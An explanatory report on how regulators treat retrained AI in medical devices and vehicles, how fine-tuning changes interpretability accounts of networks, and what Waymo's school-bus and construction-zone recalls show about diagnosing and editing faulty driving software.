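A US device manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it lists without a further submission. The agency issued guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

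- a description of the specific changes and the performance the changed device should have
- a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance; National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures among its contents
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

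Suppose the manufacturer of a stroke-flagging program plans to retrain it on scans from two new makes of scanner, and promises a sensitivity of at least 85% on new test scans (invented figures). If the retrained program reaches 87%, the manufacturer can release it and record the change in its own quality system. Releasing it at 83% would deviate from the plan. According to FDA, a deviation generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. The plan doesn't cover training the program to also detect bleeding, so the ordinary rules would apply to that change.

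The acceptance criteria belong to verification and validation, so a manufacturer can retrain under a plan without looking inside the network again. It could add an internal check to the protocol, such as confirming that alerts still don't depend on a feature that tracks the brand of scanner. But FDA also counts it as a deviation if the manufacturer cannot follow the plan. If retraining spread that feature across the network and the engineers could no longer find it, they couldn't run the check, and the program might need a new submission even if it had improved. A cautious manufacturer would probably run such checks privately, outside the plan.

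FDA's guidance also covers software that updates its own model automatically. An account of such a device could go out of date without an engineer changing the network.

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles in type-approval countries. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. It must record which vehicles will receive each update, whether the update affects any approved system, and whether the update adds or alters functions. If an update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier software or enter a safe state.

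According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on AI describes regulated safety systems as ones that don't learn on the road, so a retrained network reaches cars as a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. The regulation doesn't require anyone to explain the network. A module-level account might still help a manufacturer decide whether an update alters a function, because engineers who retrain a detector to cope with snow don't automatically know what else they have changed.

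### What retraining does to circuits and features

Retraining can leave the wording of an account true and make its predictions false. The toy sign detector used the rule

score = 2 × red + 3 × octagon − 4

Suppose retraining changes this to

score = 1.5 × red + 3.5 × octagon − 4

A clean stop sign still scores +1, and the detector still needs both features. But if snow along a sign's edges lowers the octagon value to 0.7, the old version scores the sign 2 + 2.1 − 4 = +0.1 and reports it, while the new version scores it 1.5 + 2.45 − 4 = −0.05 and misses it.

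Most of the evidence on real networks comes from fine-tuning language models, which means training them further from their existing weights. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, while the same 72 heads, with their new weights, reached 73% alone and worked in roughly the same way. The old account was therefore a good guide to the new model, but it didn't explain 9 of the 82 percentage points of accuracy.

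Wang, Hu and colleagues found less continuity in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). They used mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. The circuits kept most of their parts, but the connections between the parts changed considerably. The two results may differ because Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to learn something new. If so, the updates that improve a product most are also the most likely to make an existing account of it invalid.

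A function can also move from one part of a model to another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through their original training. They found that different attention heads took over a function at different times, while the overall method stayed the same. An account that names head 14 could therefore become wrong about which head performs the function, even though its description of the method remains true.

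Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of a model's features, usually worked on the chat version of a language model when trained on the base version, but not for every model they tried. None of this helps a manufacturer that retrains from new random weights, because there is no reason to expect a given neuron to have the same function as before. The engineers have to start the analysis again.

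After fine-tuning, the description of the architecture still holds if the architecture hasn't changed. The engineers should check whether the old dictionary still reconstructs the network's activity well enough to preserve its behaviour, and train and label a new one if it doesn't. They should also repeat every ablation and recalculate every number, which takes fairly little work because they already have the code and images. Finding what the account leaves out takes more work, because repeating old ablations can't reveal a billboard unit that appeared during retraining. For that, the engineers need new images and a fresh list of the parts they haven't explained.

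### Why a collision needs an explanation

Accidents call more directly for an explanation of causes. In May 2026, SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, proposed a clarification to the UN rules on automated driving. If the system were involved in a collision during the manufacturer's real-world or confirmatory testing, the manufacturer would have to analyze the root cause and provide an explanation. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the causal factors. Collisions after sale would stay under the separate reporting rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal without a status, so the listing does not show that it was adopted.

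The proposal doesn't define how deep a root cause has to go. An authority might accept "the detector missed the sign", or it might also ask why the detector missed it. Explaining why is the difficulty Japan raised for end-to-end systems.

### A recall in the regulator's documents

American recall reports show what manufacturers currently give as the cause of a fault. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because vehicles running it had driven past stopped school buses. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the agency.

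Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

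In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

This explanation is a few sentences long. It mentions functions such as prediction and yielding, but the smallest component listed is the entire fifth-generation driving software. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field empty, put its explanation under the description of the defect, and didn't state which functions were learned. Its evidence for the remedy is the phrase "successful validation", without the number of tests, the scenarios or the pass mark. The new release also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a good result wouldn't show which change had produced it.

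The remedy now looks doubtful. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the company finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are weaker evidence than a count of violations, because police don't see every car that passes a bus.

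One of the later incidents had a different mechanism. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, which hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

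### What an account of internals would have added

Waymo's explanation already resembles a module-level account in which the modules are functions that people designed. Engineers could have produced it from recordings of what each function passed to the next, without interpretability research.

If the prediction method was learned, an account of its internals might have explained why it misjudged school buses. Suppose it had learned that a bus with a car stopped nearby is usually about to pull out. Engineers with that account would have known to test ambulances and refuse lorries as well.

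An account of the features for priority vehicles would have been less useful. Waymo stated in its filing that those features existed before August without causing this behaviour. If engineers had tested an account of those features in July, it could still have been true in September, because the fault came from what another function now passed to them. So after an update, engineers also have to retest the parts they didn't change.

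An account of the network could not have included the assistant's wrong answer in January, but it might have explained why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing red lights on a clear, dry morning. The November fix was for cars that wrongly thought they were in the way, so it would not have helped. An investigator who treated every case of a car passing a school bus as the same fault would have missed this.

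Evidence from internals could have been more useful in another recall. In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first fault calls for different priorities and the second for better perception. The filing first promised a remedy, in June, and its July version describes changes to both recognition and priorities but gives no test results.

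Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 11 more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the recall came days after the state's ban.

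In a pipeline of designed modules, engineers could use the recorded signals to tell the two faults apart. That seems to have been possible in the flooded-road case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), where the car detected the water and slowed down but didn't stop. To do the same in an end-to-end network, engineers would need a discovered module that represents construction zones.

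### The active part and the cause

A failure can begin in the training data, a module or the specification. The example in the table is a car that misses a stop sign held by a road worker.

| Where the cause lies | Example | Evidence that would support it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every stop sign in the training images was on a pole | Retraining with hand-held signs removes the failure, and retraining with more signs on poles doesn't | Add images and retrain |
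| Module | The part that detects outlines fails when the sign is tilted | Fixed signs at the same angle also fail, and correcting that part's output restores detection | Correct or retrain that part |
| Specification | The requirement covers only fixed signs, so the planner ignores moving ones | Every part meets its written requirement and the car still drives on | Change the requirement, then the design and tests |

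Suppose the engineers replay the failure and find the pole feature at zero. When they raise it, the detector reports the sign. This shows that the feature can control the failure, but the feature was working correctly, because there was no pole. The fault is that the detector learned from its training images to require one. If an engineer changed the feature to respond to arms as well, the detector would find this sign but might also report pedestrians as stop signs.

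The school bus recall has the same structure. Switching off the features for priority vehicles would presumably have kept the cars stopped, so an ablation study would have pointed to those features. Waymo instead blamed the change in prediction. Its remedy, as described, stops the car from ranking "don't obstruct" above "stay stopped for a school bus", which suggests the specification was also at fault.

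To find the cause of a failure, engineers need to compare a case that fails with a similar one that doesn't. After an update, the most useful comparison is often with the previous version of the network, run on the same recording. A manufacturer should therefore keep the weights of every version it releases, along with each version's account.

### Repairing a network by editing it

Once engineers find a faulty part, they can try to edit it directly instead of retraining the whole network. They might set a feature to zero, as in the studies of MedGemma and the driving model GTRS, or rewrite some of the weights. An edit is quick and needs few new images, which is attractive when cars are off the road.

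The danger is that the part was also doing something useful. An earlier toy detector used whichever was stronger, the octagon or the pole:

score = 5 × max(octagon, pole) − 4

If the engineers remove the pole from the rule, the score of a bare pole falls from +1 to −4 and the false reports stop. But a sign half covered in snow, with octagon at 0.5, used to score +1 because of its pole. It now scores 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the edit also causes missed signs. Similarly, the edited GTRS model had fewer collisions but made less progress along its route.

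Locating a behaviour may not even show where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined facts stored in language models and found that the layers that causal tests identified as most important for a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit. Engineers should therefore judge an edit by its results, not by how convincing the diagnosis was.

Those results have to cover more than the original failure. The engineers should test new examples of that failure, similar failures with other causes, and related tasks such as finding yield signs. They should also repeat the full validation, including rare conditions and subgroups. FDA treats an edited network as a modified device, just like a retrained one, so the manufacturer needs a new submission if the change is significant and no authorised plan covers it.

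An edit may also not last. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed from a model came back after a little more training. If the training images still show every stop sign on a pole, the next retraining could teach the detector to rely on poles again. The engineers would have to repeat the edit and its tests after each retraining, or correct the images, which might make the edit unnecessary.
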